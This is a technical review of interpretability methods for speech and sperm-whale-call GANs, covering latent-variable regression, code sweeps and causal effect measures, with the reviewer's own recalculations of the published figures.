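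In other networks, 500 outputs were enough to identify the variables. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes a GAN that had no code and was trained on words that included reduplicated forms. Lasso regression on 500 labelled outputs singled out two variables for reduplication and one for [s], with much weaker associations for the rest. An effect is easier to detect in a small sample when it is concentrated in one or two variables than when it is spread over many.

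The training data may explain the difference. Beguš (2020), in *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations*, trained a GAN on invented words with and without a prefix, and found that a single latent variable encoded the prefix. The recordings varied much less than those in TIMIT, which has 630 speakers, and he suggests that networks learn a sharper encoding sooner from less variable data. This is plausible but uncertain, because the comparison covers only a few networks, which also differ in other ways. One can label a few hundred outputs, fit the regression, and then keep adding labels and refitting until the top of the ranking stops changing.

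### Hand labels or automatic measurement

Regression needs fewer labels because every random output carries information about all 100 variables at once. Pushing each variable in both directions, with 100 outputs per direction, would take 20,000 labels, and Beguš ruled out testing the whole latent space as impractical.

That objection doesn't apply when a program can measure the outcome. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, a click detector processed the outputs for 2,500 sets of noise values at every setting of every bit. This produced more than 250,000 generated calls, too many to label by hand. A program can also return a number, such as a click count, which holds more information than a yes or no. Because measuring each output takes so little effort, an experimenter can skip the search and push every latent variable directly.

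In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) changed the latent variables of a trained image generator and measured how its pictures changed. They used the correlations to identify a set of variables that control each kind of content.

A generator's outputs can be strange enough to mislead a program, which was designed for real recordings. For an [s], a trained listener is probably safer, provided that the listener has no stake in the answer. In his later work on codes, Beguš gave the outputs to a phonetically trained speaker who did not know the details of the experiment. Having an impartial listener matters most for sounds like those of variable 14, where an experimenter hoping for an [s] could easily hear one.

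### Where to cut the list

Beguš calls the cut after seven variables somewhat arbitrary and thinks that others probably affect [s] too. The published numbers support this. In the linear model with 77 variables, the top seven account for only about 30% of the variation in the log-odds of an [s], and the other 70 account for the rest (own calculation, with the same approximation as before).

This makes no difference to someone who wants one variable to push, since any of the top few will do. But it means the evidence doesn't support a statement such as "the network encodes [s] in seven variables", because seven is only the number of variables that stand out from the rest in this sample.

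### What the regression leaves out

The regression uses only outputs from the training range, so it can rank a variable low even though the variable produces [s] reliably outside that range, as happened with variables 41 and 98. A variable may also rank high even though some other property dominates its output at extreme values. The ranking is therefore a list of variables to try, and only the sweep shows what each one does.

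None of the six models includes interactions between variables. If one variable produced an [s] only when another was positive, the models would average over both cases and underestimate the first variable's effect. Interactions do occur in these networks. In the experiment with invented words, the prefix changed the sounds around it, and Beguš traced such changes to the prefix variable acting together with another variable. A regression can include products of pairs of variables, but 100 variables form 4,950 pairs, far too many to estimate from a few hundred positive cases. It is more workable to find the strongest single variables first and then test pairs among them.

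The largest limitation of regression is that it can only find properties someone has thought to label. A phonetician can list many candidates for English, but the list for whale calls is short and possibly wrong, which is a reason to train a code.

### Training a code instead

If the latent variables include a code, the experimenter knows before training which of them should be informative. ciwGAN and fiwGAN require training a third network, the Q-network, which has the same architecture as the discriminator apart from its last layer. Training time is still modest, since the largest fiwGAN, trained on ten times as many clips as the [s] network, took about four days on one graphics card. The code has to be there from the start of training, so anyone who has only a finished generator without a code must search its noise variables.

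Finding out what the code represents also requires labels. Beguš used 100 outputs for each code value, so a network with five words needed 500. *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously* (2022) reports the same procedure for two networks with eight words each, one with a one-hot code and one with a binary code. A phonetician from outside the research team labelled 1,600 outputs, which were generated with the active code variables set to 3. Some codes produced the same word almost every time. All 100 outputs for one code in the one-hot network were *greasy*, and 99 of 100 for one code in the binary network were *water*.

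These numbers are far below the 3,800 of the regression, but they grow quickly as a binary code gets longer. A 13-bit code has 8,192 combinations, and when Beguš trained a network with such a code on the 6,229 different words in TIMIT, he examined only 70 of the combinations. Trying each bit separately leaves only 13 candidates, although a single bit may stand for part of a word, which is harder to recognise than a whole word.

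A code can also represent something other than the property a researcher is looking for. Training a five-word ciwGAN does not make any code variable represent [s], but researchers can search for [s] specifically with a regression on the noise variables. The code is therefore more useful for exploring what is in the data than for finding one known property.

The size of the code sets the number of classes available, and the experimenter has to choose it before seeing any results. Beguš found that his networks worked best when the number of classes matched the number of words, so choosing the best size requires knowing how many words there are.

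A binary code can be too small even when it has as many combinations as there are words. In the eight-word network with three bits, no word became firmly tied to the code 000, and *like* and *year* seemed to share another code. The code 000 also can't be pushed, because pushing a code means replacing its ones with larger numbers, and 000 has no ones. Beguš recommends using one word fewer than the number of combinations.

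With too many bits, a network can give one word several codes and leave other codes without a clear word. In the 13-bit network, six words, mostly common ones such as *the* and *that*, had two or three codes each. Of the 70 codes he examined, 29 mostly gave one recognisable word, 27 gave a regular sound pattern that he could not identify as a particular word, and 14 gave nothing clear. Some of the 27 may represent parts of words, but poor audio quality could produce the same result.

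No one knows the right number of bits for whale calls. The researchers used five bits, which give 32 combinations, for recordings of five known call types, so the bits could combine in ways the existing classification doesn't cover. They treat the size of the code as only "a rough prior" and report that their method was robust to the number of bits. Anyone using a code on unfamiliar data should run the same check by training networks with smaller and larger codes and keeping the properties that appear in all of them.

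## Choosing how far to push and sweeping the range

After choosing a latent variable, an experimenter has to decide how far to push it. Beguš set latent variable 11 of the [s] network to two extreme values. At −15, 87 of 100 outputs contained an [s], and at −25, 96 did. That gain is small for such a large extra push, and barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04, own calculation). At −25, the hiss had also saturated, so its loudness no longer carried any information.

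A value like −25 is good for finding out whether a variable can produce an [s], but poor for finding out how the [s] changes. Beguš used a sweep with much narrower limits to study those changes.

### A sweep from −4.5 to 4.5

Beguš moved each of the seven leading variables from −4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5, which gives 19 outputs for each set of noise values. He chose these limits after inspecting outputs and finding that the loudness of the [s] hardly changed beyond about ±3.5. He analysed only the 29 sets of noise values that produced an [s] at some point. The results therefore describe how an [s] changes when it is present, but not how often a given value produces one.

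As variable 11 rose from −4.5, the hiss grew fainter until it disappeared. It disappeared at a different value for each set of noise values, so the variable has no fixed threshold for [s]. Beguš suggests that the hiss may be louder in some contexts in the training data, and that removing it there takes a larger change.

His counts allow a rough estimate of where the [s] usually disappeared. He measured 1,088 outputs in 161 sweeps, about 6.8 per sweep, and stopped each sweep when the [s] was gone. If every sweep had an [s] at its extreme end and moved inwards from 4.5 in steps of 0.5, the last [s] came at about 1.6 on average, still outside the training range (own calculation). This fits the small effect estimated earlier for a single variable at its training limit.

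As the hiss of the [s] faded during the sweep, a puff of air often appeared after the following *p*, *t* or *k*. English has this puff at the start of *pit* but not after the [s] of *spit*, so the outputs followed the same pattern as English speech. This change can't be seen at −25, because nearly every output there contains an [s]. Beguš describes it from examples and did not count how often it happened. In some outputs the hiss gradually turned into the puff of air, so the annotator has to decide where the [s] ends.

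### Loudness and spectrum of the [s]

A fading hiss could simply mean that the whole output is getting quieter. To check this, Beguš measured the peak intensity of the [s] and of the vowel after it, and calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{I_{s}}{I_{s} + I_{\text{vowel}}}$$

The ratio falls when the hiss fades faster than the vowel. Because the [s] disappeared at different values, he rescaled every sweep so that 0 was the most extreme value with an [s] and 1 was the last value before it disappeared. The ratio fell along this scale for six of the seven variables. For the other, variable 74, the fitted curve did not differ significantly from a flat line.

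The check has a small weakness if he used decibel values, as he did in his plots of the hiss. Subtracting the same number of decibels from two sounds of different loudness slightly changes the ratio of their decibel values, so a small part of the fall could come from a general drop in volume.

Beguš then asked whether the seven variables produce the same kind of [s]. He divided each [s] into ten equal parts and measured the spectrum's centre of gravity, skew and kurtosis in each part. The centre of gravity is the average frequency, weighted by energy. Skew describes whether the energy is spread unevenly around that average, and kurtosis describes how sharply the spectrum peaks.

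The spectra of the [s] generally did not differ significantly between variables at the last value before the [s] disappeared, but they did at the most extreme values, usually ±4.5. The [s] of variable 11 differed from those of most other variables in centre of gravity, and from those of variables 26 and 29 in kurtosis. The [s] of variable 74 had a distinctive skew. Beguš concludes that the seven variables together control whether [s] is present, that each shapes its spectrum differently, and that the main function of variable 74 is probably to shape the spectrum.

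The measurements are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Even in an untrained network, two variables would sound different at extreme values, because each amplifies its own waveform. A faint hiss is also harder to measure, so real differences near the point of disappearance could go unnoticed. The differences at ±4.5 are a good reason to check more outputs between −1 and 1 for the same differences before assigning each variable a role.

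### Codes set to 5, 10 and 15

In the eight-word fiwGAN, Beguš first replaced the 1s in each code with 2. For the six words with a clear code of their own, between 46% and 61% of the outputs were the expected word. He chose this low value because mixed results reveal more about what the network has learned. He then tried higher values with the same network.

| Bits that are on | Word | Outputs in 100 at 5 | Outputs in 100 at 15 |
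|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | *dark* | 93 | 100 |
| 1 and 2 | *ask* | 97 | 100 |
| 1 | *greasy* | not reported | 93 |
| 1 and 3 | *suit* | not reported | 87, with a different vowel |
| 3 | *carry* | not reported | 100 |
| 2 | *water* | not reported | 100, in a reduced form |
| 2 and 3 | *like* and *year* | both words | a blend, closer to *like* |

The code 000, which has no nonzero value to push, is missing. Beguš did these counts himself, without the impartial listener he used elsewhere, which matters for borderline cases such as *suit*.

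At these values, the outputs for each code were almost identical, even though the 97 noise variables were randomised each time. Beguš takes these outputs to be the network's prototype of each word. As explained earlier, the network's arithmetic would make them nearly identical in any case, so the better evidence for his interpretation is that they are recognisable words and that each code produces a different one.

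The details of these words are less reliable. The vowel of *suit* moved towards the middle of the mouth, and *water* kept only its main sounds, sometimes losing its last vowel. An extreme value can identify the word that a code stands for, but the output doesn't reliably show how the network normally pronounces it.

Extreme values can also hide a weaker effect. With all three bits at 2, the code for *dark* gave 35 outputs with an [s], including a few that sounded like *start*. With the bits at 5, seven outputs sounded like *sark*, and at 15 all 100 were *dark*. The outputs with an [s] were part of the evidence that bit 1 encodes [s], and someone who tested only at 15 would have missed them.

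Setting the code shared by *like* and *year* to higher values made the output harder to interpret. At 5, the generator produced both words, so a listener could tell that the code represented both. At 10 and 15, it produced only a blend of the two, which Beguš found difficult to characterise.

In the table, the effect of a bit also depends on the other bits. Turning on bit 3 changes *greasy* to *suit*, *ask* to *dark*, and *water* to the blend, and these changes have no obvious property in common. Bit 1 has a more regular effect. Turning it on adds an [s] when it changes *carry* to *suit* and *water* to *ask*, but it also changes the blend to *dark*.

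### From a plain word to a reduplicated one

Comparing the outputs at the two ends of a sweep can show more than the strength of an effect. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* did this with a ciwGAN that has a two-variable one-hot code and was trained on 996 recordings of words with and without reduplication. Beguš generated 100 outputs at each of four settings.

| First code variable | Second code variable | Plain words | Reduplicated words |
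|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 13 | 87 |

In the first two rows, the code already influences reduplication at its training values. The same tendency is much stronger in the last two, which makes it easier to see what the code stands for.

These rates don't show whether the generator copies a syllable of the word it would otherwise produce or just switches to an unrelated reduplicated word. To find out, Beguš lowered the first code variable from 1.5 to 0 and then raised the second from 0 to 1.5, in steps of 0.125. He did this for 100 sets of noise values, generating 25 outputs for each set.

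In 55 sets, the output stayed plain or stayed reduplicated throughout. In the other 45 it changed, and in about 25 of those the two forms were the same word except for the copied syllable, as when *daji* became *dadaji*. In the rest, other sounds changed too. If chance alone made the two forms match one time in five, a generous assumption, only nine of the 45 would match. Beguš expects that smaller steps would have produced more pairs that differ only in the copied syllable.

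The 55 unchanged sets probably result from the narrow limits. At 1.5, the noise variables still determine the form of many words, while at 5 the code determines it almost every time. A sweep that is too narrow can make a variable seem to have no effect for more than half of the noise values.

Beguš also used extreme values to try to produce reduplicated words beginning with [s], which appeared in the training data only without reduplication. He labelled 1,000 outputs, used regression to find that noise variable 90 was linked to [s], and then raised both this variable and the reduplication code. With variable 90 at 7 and the code at 7.25, about 33 of 100 outputs were reduplicated words with [s], such as *sasiru*. The others had a different first consonant or no reduplication.

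If the generator had only learned to attach syllables such as *pa* or *ta*, forcing both properties should have produced words such as *pasiru*. Beguš found no outputs in which the copied consonant clearly differed from the original, which is good evidence that the generator had learned to copy.

A plain WaveGAN trained on the same words did much worse when he pushed one noise variable for reduplication and one for [s]. One pair of variables produced a reduplicated [s] in 1 of 100 outputs, and another pair in 4. Unrounded settings such as 7.25 and −9.25 suggest that he tried several values, so these rates may be close to the best that each network can do.

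### Sweeping one variable while another stays pushed

Some regularities in speech only appear when two properties occur together. Beguš studied such regularities with a GAN trained on 270 recordings of invented words by one speaker. Many of the words had a prefix whose vowel depended on the first vowel of the word it was added to, a pattern linguists call vowel harmony. *Rinu* became *enrinu*, where *e* and *i* are both made at the front of the mouth, while *jalu* became *ojalu*, where *o* and *a* are both made further back.

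Latent variable 16 controlled the prefix. At −4.5, all 100 outputs had a prefix, and at 4.5 only one output did. Among ordinary random outputs, 42% had a prefix. A second regression linked variable 17 to the first vowel of the word. Beguš held variable 16 at −2.5 to keep the prefix and moved variable 17 from −6 to 6 in steps of 1, for 60 sets of noise values. Of the 780 outputs, 635 (81%) had a prefix.

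Over the sweep, the share of front vowels in the word fell gradually from almost 100% to almost zero. Each step cut the odds of a front vowel by about two thirds (calculated from the published slope). The vowel of the prefix usually changed too, although Beguš did not manipulate it directly. A single extreme setting would have shown that the prefix and the word matched, but not that changing one changes the other.

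Mismatched vowels were more common in the middle of the sweep, where the word's vowel was neither clearly front nor clearly back, but the trend was not statistically significant. If it is real, testing only at −6 and 6 would overestimate how reliably the network follows the rule. In ordinary outputs, which all come from the middle of the range, about 77% of the prefixed words had matching vowels.

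Individual sweeps were less orderly than the average. Sometimes the vowel did not change at all, and more rarely it changed in the opposite direction.

### Settings in later work

All of these results come from small networks that Beguš trained in 2020 and 2021 on between 270 and 5,463 short recordings. The latent values used with them do not carry over to other generators. The fiwGAN trained on all the words of TIMIT gave unintelligible output far outside the training range, so Beguš kept its code at 1.0 or 1.1.

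Later work has not settled on a standard value either. *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously* (2022) set codes to 3. *CiwaGAN* (2023), which generates speech through articulatory representations, used 20 for each of nine codes and reports that audio quality remained high. The sperm whale study tested values up to 12.5.

Šegedin and Beguš fed a code variable's weights directly into the convolutional layers, so they did not have to choose a value for the variable. But this method gives only one output for each variable, so it cannot show where an effect begins or how it combines with the noise variables.

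### Working rules for a new generator

The published studies seldom give reasons for the settings they use. The rules below are based partly on the studies' methods and partly on inferences from their results.

To set the limit, a researcher can generate about ten outputs at each of the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and look for the point where the outcome stops changing and the point where noise or distortion makes it impossible to measure. The sweep should reach a little beyond the first point and stop before the second. In the whale study, the second point set the limit.

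Each variable and each outcome needs its own limit. In the [s] network, the loudness of the hiss levelled off near 3.5, while the share of outputs with an [s] was apparently still rising between −15 and −25. Variable 14 gave its clearest [s] near 2.5.

Small steps matter most inside the training range and just outside it. The [s] sweep used steps of 0.5, so only five of its 19 values lay between −1 and 1. The vowel sweep used steps of 1, which put only three of its 13 values in that range. That is too few to show whether an effect is gradual there. Steps of 0.25 or less between −2 and 2, and of 1 further out, would concentrate the outputs where they are most useful. If the property changes abruptly between two values, a second sweep can use smaller steps between them.

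Starting with one variable is best because any change in the output then has only one possible cause. But some properties depend on a combination of variables. In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations* (2023), a ciwGAN trained on French-like data with nasal sounds tended to produce nasal vowels when variable 16 was positive and variable 88 was negative. Sweeping variable 16 alone, with variable 88 left random, would mix outputs that met both conditions with outputs that did not.

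Bits of a code can also work in combination. In the fiwGAN trained on all of TIMIT, six codes with bits 5, 6 and 7 on and bit 12 off each often produced words beginning with [k]. None of the other 64 codes Beguš examined did so reliably.

When two variables are pushed at the same time, their effects should be similar in strength, or the stronger one may hide the weaker one. A variable that only has to keep a property in place, like the prefix variable at −2.5, needs only the smallest magnitude that does so in most outputs.

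The remaining code variables should keep values that occurred in training. In a one-hot code, this means setting them all to zero. Zero is also a reasonable start in a binary code, and the whale researchers used it, but the results then apply only to that combination. Turning on a bit can have different effects depending on the other bits, so the experimenter should repeat the sweep with some of them set to 1.

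Every setting should use the same sets of noise values. Otherwise, Beguš could not have matched *daji* with *dadaji*, because the two outputs would have differed for reasons unrelated to the code. Outputs that share a set of noise values are not independent, so the 780 outputs of the vowel sweep count as only 60 cases. Beguš allowed for this by giving each set its own curve or slope in his statistical models.

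A sweep of a noise variable should cover both directions, because the effects in one may not mirror those in the other. Sweeping to the opposite extreme also shows whether a variable that adds a property can remove it. This is most informative for a common property, such as the prefix, which fell from 42% of outputs to 1%. It is less informative for [s], which most ordinary outputs already lack.

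It is better to increase a code variable before trying negative values, because training gives less support for them. Negative values are still worth trying, but a strange result from one is weak evidence of what the code represents.

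## Measuring the effect: the sperm whale experiment

No one can label whale calls by ear, as Beguš did with English words, so in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero measured generated calls with a program. They analysed the results like those of a drug trial, with the value of a bit as the dose. They call this approach causal disentanglement with extreme values, and it is the most fully measured use of the procedure so far. Raising one bit from −1 to 12.5 added about 1.3 clicks to the average call, and two other bits changed the sound of the clicks.

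### Recordings and network

Sperm whales exchange short sequences of clicks, which biologists call codas and sort into types by the number and timing of the clicks. The recordings come from tags attached to whales off Dominica between 2014 and 2018. They contain about 22 types, but the two most common make up 65% of all codas. Beguš, Leban and Gero kept only the five most common types and left out recordings with too much sound from other whales, which left 2,209 codas for training.

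Four of the five types have five clicks. In 1+1+3, the first two clicks are further apart and the last three closer together, while 5R1, 5R2 and 5R3 are regular sequences that differ in tempo. The fifth type, 4R2, has four clicks, so the generator trained only on codas of four or five clicks.

According to the notes to their code, listed as Ecosyste.ms' *approaching-an-unknown-communication-system*, the researchers added a random stretch of silence at the front of each recording, because every extracted coda would otherwise have had a click at the very start. Each training example was 65,536 values long, or about two seconds at 32,000 values per second. Training the fiwGAN, with its five bits and 95 noise variables, took about three days on one graphics card.

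### The same 2,500 calls at every dose

The researchers drew 2,500 sets of values for the noise variables. For each of the five bits, they raised the bit from −1 to 12.5 in 22 steps of about 0.61, kept the other four at zero, and generated a call from each of the 2,500 sets at every setting.

The researchers chose both limits of the sweep based on output quality. Below −1, the generator produced plain noise too often for them to measure anything. They set the upper limit at 12.5 to keep their measurements consistent despite the growing noise.

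A program counted the clicks. According to the preprint's appendix, it keeps only frequencies between 2 and 16 kHz, ignores peaks less than 0.4 times the height of the tallest, and requires at least 40 milliseconds between clicks. The height limit helps exclude the fainter clicks of other whales, which the generator had learned to imitate along with the codas. If several sets of peaks meet these conditions, the program selects the most evenly spaced set, which could affect measurements of regularity.

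In a drug trial, a patient either takes the drug or does not, so no one can observe what would have happened to that patient otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers work around it by assigning patients to groups at random and comparing the group averages. Some trials give each patient both treatments in turn, but the first may still be acting when the second begins.

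A generator keeps no memory of earlier inputs, so the experimenter can treat one set of noise values as a patient and give it every dose without any effect carrying over. The same noise values and code should produce the same call each time, and the researchers report that any differences between such repeats were imperceptible.

Any difference between a call generated with the bit at −1 and one generated from the same noise values with the bit at 12.5 must therefore come from the bit. Beguš, Leban and Gero call this "causality under the model" because it concerns only the generator. In the preprint's abstract, they still concluded that sperm whales encode information in properties such as the number of clicks. In the published abstract, they instead describe these properties as the main ones the model uses to generate believable and informative calls.

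### Average and incremental effects

The first measure is the average treatment effect (ATE). With *Ȳ*(*t*) for the mean outcome over the 2,500 noise sets when the bit is at *t*, and *t*′ for the baseline setting, it is

$$\text{ATE}(t) = \bar Y(t) - \bar Y(t')$$

If the calls had 3.2 clicks on average at the baseline and 4.4 at a higher setting, the ATE at that setting would be 1.2 clicks. Repeating the calculation at every setting gives a curve for each bit.

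A bit has no obvious baseline, unlike a drug trial, where the baseline is no drug. The researchers used −1 in some comparisons and 1 in others. The choice of baseline shifts each bit's whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The size of the shift differs between bits, so the choice can change how they compare at a given setting.

The second measure, the incremental causal effect (ICE), compares each setting with one slightly higher:

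$$\text{ICE}(t) = \mathbb{E}[Y(t+\delta)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(t)]$$

The statisticians Rothenhäusler and Yu proposed this measure in 2019 for a very small increase δ. The researchers estimated it by taking the difference in outcome between neighbouring settings, dividing it by the step size, and averaging over the 2,500 noise sets. This gives the slope of the outcome at each point of the sweep.

Each call has a whole number of clicks, but the mean across calls can still change smoothly because only some calls gain or lose a click at each step. At a slope of 0.096 clicks per unit, a step of 0.61 adds a net total of about six clicks per hundred calls.

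To summarise a bit in one number, the researchers averaged the slopes over all the steps:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\bar Y(t_k) - \bar Y(t_{k-1})}{h}$$

Here *K* is the number of steps and *h* is the step size. The researchers present the result as an analogue of the ATE that needs no baseline.

### What the average slope measures

When all steps have the same size, the sum is easy to simplify. Each intermediate mean appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

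$$\hat\theta = \frac{\bar Y(t_K) - \bar Y(t_0)}{Kh}$$

For example, suppose the mean number of clicks at four settings is 3.2, 3.0, 3.9 and 4.4. The changes from each setting to the next are −0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. This is the last mean minus the first, so the two means in between don't affect the total.

The average ICE over the whole sweep is therefore the ATE at 12.5, with −1 as the baseline, divided by 13.5. So the average ICE also has a baseline, which is the lowest setting it includes. Because the ATE and the average ICE come from the same two means, agreement between them is not independent support for a finding. Only the ICE at individual settings is free of this dependence.

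The first two columns of numbers below are the preprint's average slopes for the number of clicks. The other three, calculated for this report, give the change in clicks, which is the slope multiplied by the length of the range.

| Bit | Average ICE, −1 to 12.5 | Average ICE above 1 | Change in clicks, −1 to 12.5 | Change above 1 | Change from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | −0.082 | −0.4 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
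| 1 | 0.096 | 0.079 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −0.039 | −0.087 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −0.007 | −0.038 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.046 | −0.083 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.3 |

The last two columns may be off by about a tenth of a click, because with steps of this size the sweep has no setting at exactly 1.

Bit 1 is the only one that increases the number of clicks over the whole sweep. Its total of 1.3 roughly matches a plot in the preprint, where the mean rises from about 3.2 clicks to about 4.4. From this and the shape of the curves, Beguš, Leban and Gero conclude that bit 1 is the bit primarily associated with the number of clicks. They identified the same bit using the standard deviation of the click count, so they also describe it as encoding the range of click counts the generator produces.

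For some bits, the average slope depends heavily on the starting point. The slope above 1 is five times as steep as over the whole sweep for bit 3, and about three times as steep for bit 0, because the whole sweep includes a rise below 1 that cancels part of the later fall. For bit 1, the two averages are similar.

Raising any of the five bits from −1 to 1 adds clicks, and bit 1 adds neither the most nor the fewest. The researchers describe the bits as highly entangled in this interval. Bit 1 differs from the others only above 1, where raising it continues to add clicks while raising the others reduces them. At least part of the increase between −1 and 1 probably occurs because the output near −1 is often plain noise. The averages do not isolate the change from 0 to 1, the only two values the bits took in training, so they cannot establish that bit 1 controls the number of clicks at those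 values.

An average slope also doesn't show where a change occurs. Bit 4 averages −0.083 above 1, and a steady decline to 12.5 could produce that average. Most of the loss must occur not far above 1, however, because the researchers report that the bit's ICE returns to fluctuating around zero and that the ATE curves of all bits except bit 1 become roughly flat. The curve of bit 3 flattens at a different level from the rest, which fits its smaller loss in the table. Because four bits lose clicks together, there is reason to suspect a cause in the generator that has little to do with what each bit encodes.

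### Dividing the credit between a bit and the noise

The third check measures how much of the outcome depends on the bit and how much on the 95 noise variables. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model, made of boosted decision trees, to predict the number of clicks from all 100 latent variables. Each tree sorts calls by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether bit 1 is above 6, and gives a prediction for each final group, or leaf. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

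They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. For a single call, it starts from the average prediction and adds what the model learns from each latent variable in turn. The credit for a variable is the change in the prediction when its value becomes known. Because this change can depend on which variables are already known, the method averages it over all possible orders. The credits φ add up exactly:

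$$\text{prediction} = \text{average prediction} + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2 + \dots + \varphi_{100}$$

In the sweep of bit 1, that bit received more credit for the number of clicks than any noise variable, and its high values consistently raised the prediction. In the sweep of bit 3, the credit that bit received at high values varied much more from call to call.

The researchers left out the usual restrictions that stop such models from fitting chance patterns. If the effect is still linked to the same bit in a model that is free to fit false patterns, the link is less likely to be an accident of one analysis. They varied the maximum number of leaves per tree and tested each model on the 10% of noise sets they had held back. For the number of clicks, trees with up to 13 leaves predicted the held-back calls best. For the regularity of the clicks, larger trees fit more and more false patterns in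 the sweep of bit 2, but not in the sweep of bit 1.

Each model in this check covers the sweep of only one bit, so the other four bits are always zero and can receive no credit. The bit also varies over 13.5 units, while every noise variable stays within a range of 2. That difference alone could easily give the bit the most credit, so comparing bits with each other is more informative than comparing a bit with the noise. Although the check uses a different method, its trees learn from the same click counts as the other measures, so any counting errors affect it too.

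### Spacing and regularity of the clicks

The researchers measured the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between clicks in each call. A smaller standard deviation means a more regular rhythm. Calls with more clicks tend to have shorter intervals, so the researchers analysed calls separately by number of clicks, from two to eleven.

The table gives the preprint's average slopes for bits 0 and 1. The appendix gives no unit, but seconds would fit the length of a coda.

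| Clicks in the call | Mean interval, bit 0 | Mean interval, bit 1 | Standard deviation, bit 0 | Standard deviation, bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.013 | −0.018 | −0.004 | −0.013 |
| 3 | −0.002 | −0.011 | 0.005 | −0.009 |
| 4 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.023 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.009 | 0.023 | −0.006 |
| 6 | 0.005 | −0.007 | 0.019 | −0.005 |
| 7 | 0.004 | −0.006 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| 8 | 0.004 | −0.003 | 0.016 | −0.001 |
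| 9 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.037 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 0.008 | −0.003 | 0.019 | −0.007 |
| 11 | no calls | −0.007 | no calls | −0.005 |

Raising bit 1 brings the clicks closer together and makes them more regular, however many there are. For five-click calls, a slope of −0.009 would shorten each interval by about 0.12 seconds over the whole sweep, and the call by about half a second (own calculation).

To compare the bits, the researchers gave each one a sign score. For each number of clicks, they added 1 if the slope was positive and subtracted 1 if it was negative.

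| Bit | Sign score, mean interval | Sign score, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −4 | −8 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

Bit 1 has the lowest possible score for both outcomes, which is the main evidence that it also encodes spacing and regularity. However, the score doesn't reflect the size of the effects, and it gives the rare eleven-click calls as much weight as the common ones. Bit 3 scores −8 on the standard deviation, close to bit 1, although the researchers point out that its effects were smaller.

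Two details make the scores less reliable than they look. Bit 0's scores and bit 3's score on the standard deviation add up only if the missing eleven-click value counts as −1. Also, the standard deviation slopes in the table's first row should be zero, because a call with two clicks has only one interval, which cannot vary. They aren't zero, so that row probably reflects something other than regularity within a call.

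If the two-click row is excluded, bit 0 makes the rhythm less regular for every number of clicks from three to ten. Its effect is then as consistent as bit 1's, but in the opposite direction, and almost four times as large for five-click calls. The generator may well use both bits to control rhythm. The absolute sizes of these effects are uncertain, since the preprint's plot of the same outcome for bit 1 has a scale of only a few millionths.

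Sorting calls by their number of clicks also weakens the design. Bit 1 changes that number, so the noise sets that give five clicks at a low setting are partly different from those that give five clicks at 12.5. A row therefore doesn't compare the same 2,500 noise sets at every setting, and some of the difference between settings may come from which noise sets end up in the row. Following only the noise sets that keep the same number of clicks between neighbouring settings would avoid this but leave a smaller sample.

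### Codas with up to eleven clicks

No training coda had more than five clicks, but the generator produced calls with as many as eleven. Some resembled 9R, a real type with nine clicks that the researchers had left out of the training set. The generator also made calls with only two or three clicks. These must be common at low values of bit 1, where the mean was about 3.2 clicks.

No eleven-click calls occurred when the researchers varied bit 0 or bit 3. They attribute this to bit 1, which stayed at zero in those sweeps. But bit 1 also stayed at zero in the sweeps of bits 2 and 4, which did produce some eleven-click calls, so a long call does not require a high value of bit 1.

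In real codas, more clicks often go with shorter intervals and a more regular rhythm. Gero and colleagues suggested in 2016 that whales limit the duration of codas to avoid overlapping with the next coda in an exchange. Bit 1 increases the number of clicks, shortens the intervals and makes them more regular, so Beguš, Leban and Gero argue that the generator learned this relationship without being trained on the longer codas.

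Any generator of this kind would produce part of the relationship, because its output lasts only about two seconds. The intervals in an eleven-click call therefore cannot average more than about 0.2 seconds, while those in a five-click call can average 0.5 (own calculation). This limit does not explain the regular rhythm, or why bit 1 shortens the intervals in calls with the same number of clicks. Those two results are better evidence for the researchers' view, provided that the extra clicks are not bursts of noise.

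### Frequency of the clicks

For the acoustic outcomes, the researchers split each generated call into clicks and calculated the mean frequency of each click, weighted by energy. One outcome was the average of these frequencies across the call, which is higher when the clicks sound brighter. Another was their standard deviation, which is higher when the clicks differ more in mean frequency.

| Bit | Mean frequency, −1 to 12.5 | Mean frequency, above 1 | Variation between clicks, −1 to 12.5 | Variation between clicks, above 1 |
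|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.15 | 128.58 | −21.17 | −10.42 |
| 1 | −30.07 | 10.99 | −21.99 | −10.42 |
| 2 | −44.55 | 4.56 | −35.85 | −30.74 |
| 3 | −45.48 | −8.71 | 7.37 | 21.09 |
| 4 | −53.95 | −15.18 | −34.01 | −21.83 |

These are again average slopes. The preprint gives no unit for them, but they are probably in hertz per unit of the bit. A slope of 128.58 over the 11.5 units above 1 gives a rise of about 1,480, which matches the plotted curve for bit 0, whose scale goes up to 1,500. A rise of 1,480 Hz is plausible for clicks that the program measures between 2,000 and 16,000 Hz, whereas 1,480 kHz would be impossible.

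At values above 1, bit 0 affects mean frequency far more than the other bits, whose slopes lie between −15 and 11. The difference is clearer than for the number of clicks, where bit 1 and the other bits had effects of similar size in opposite directions. Beguš, Leban and Gero conclude that bit 0 encodes mean frequency.

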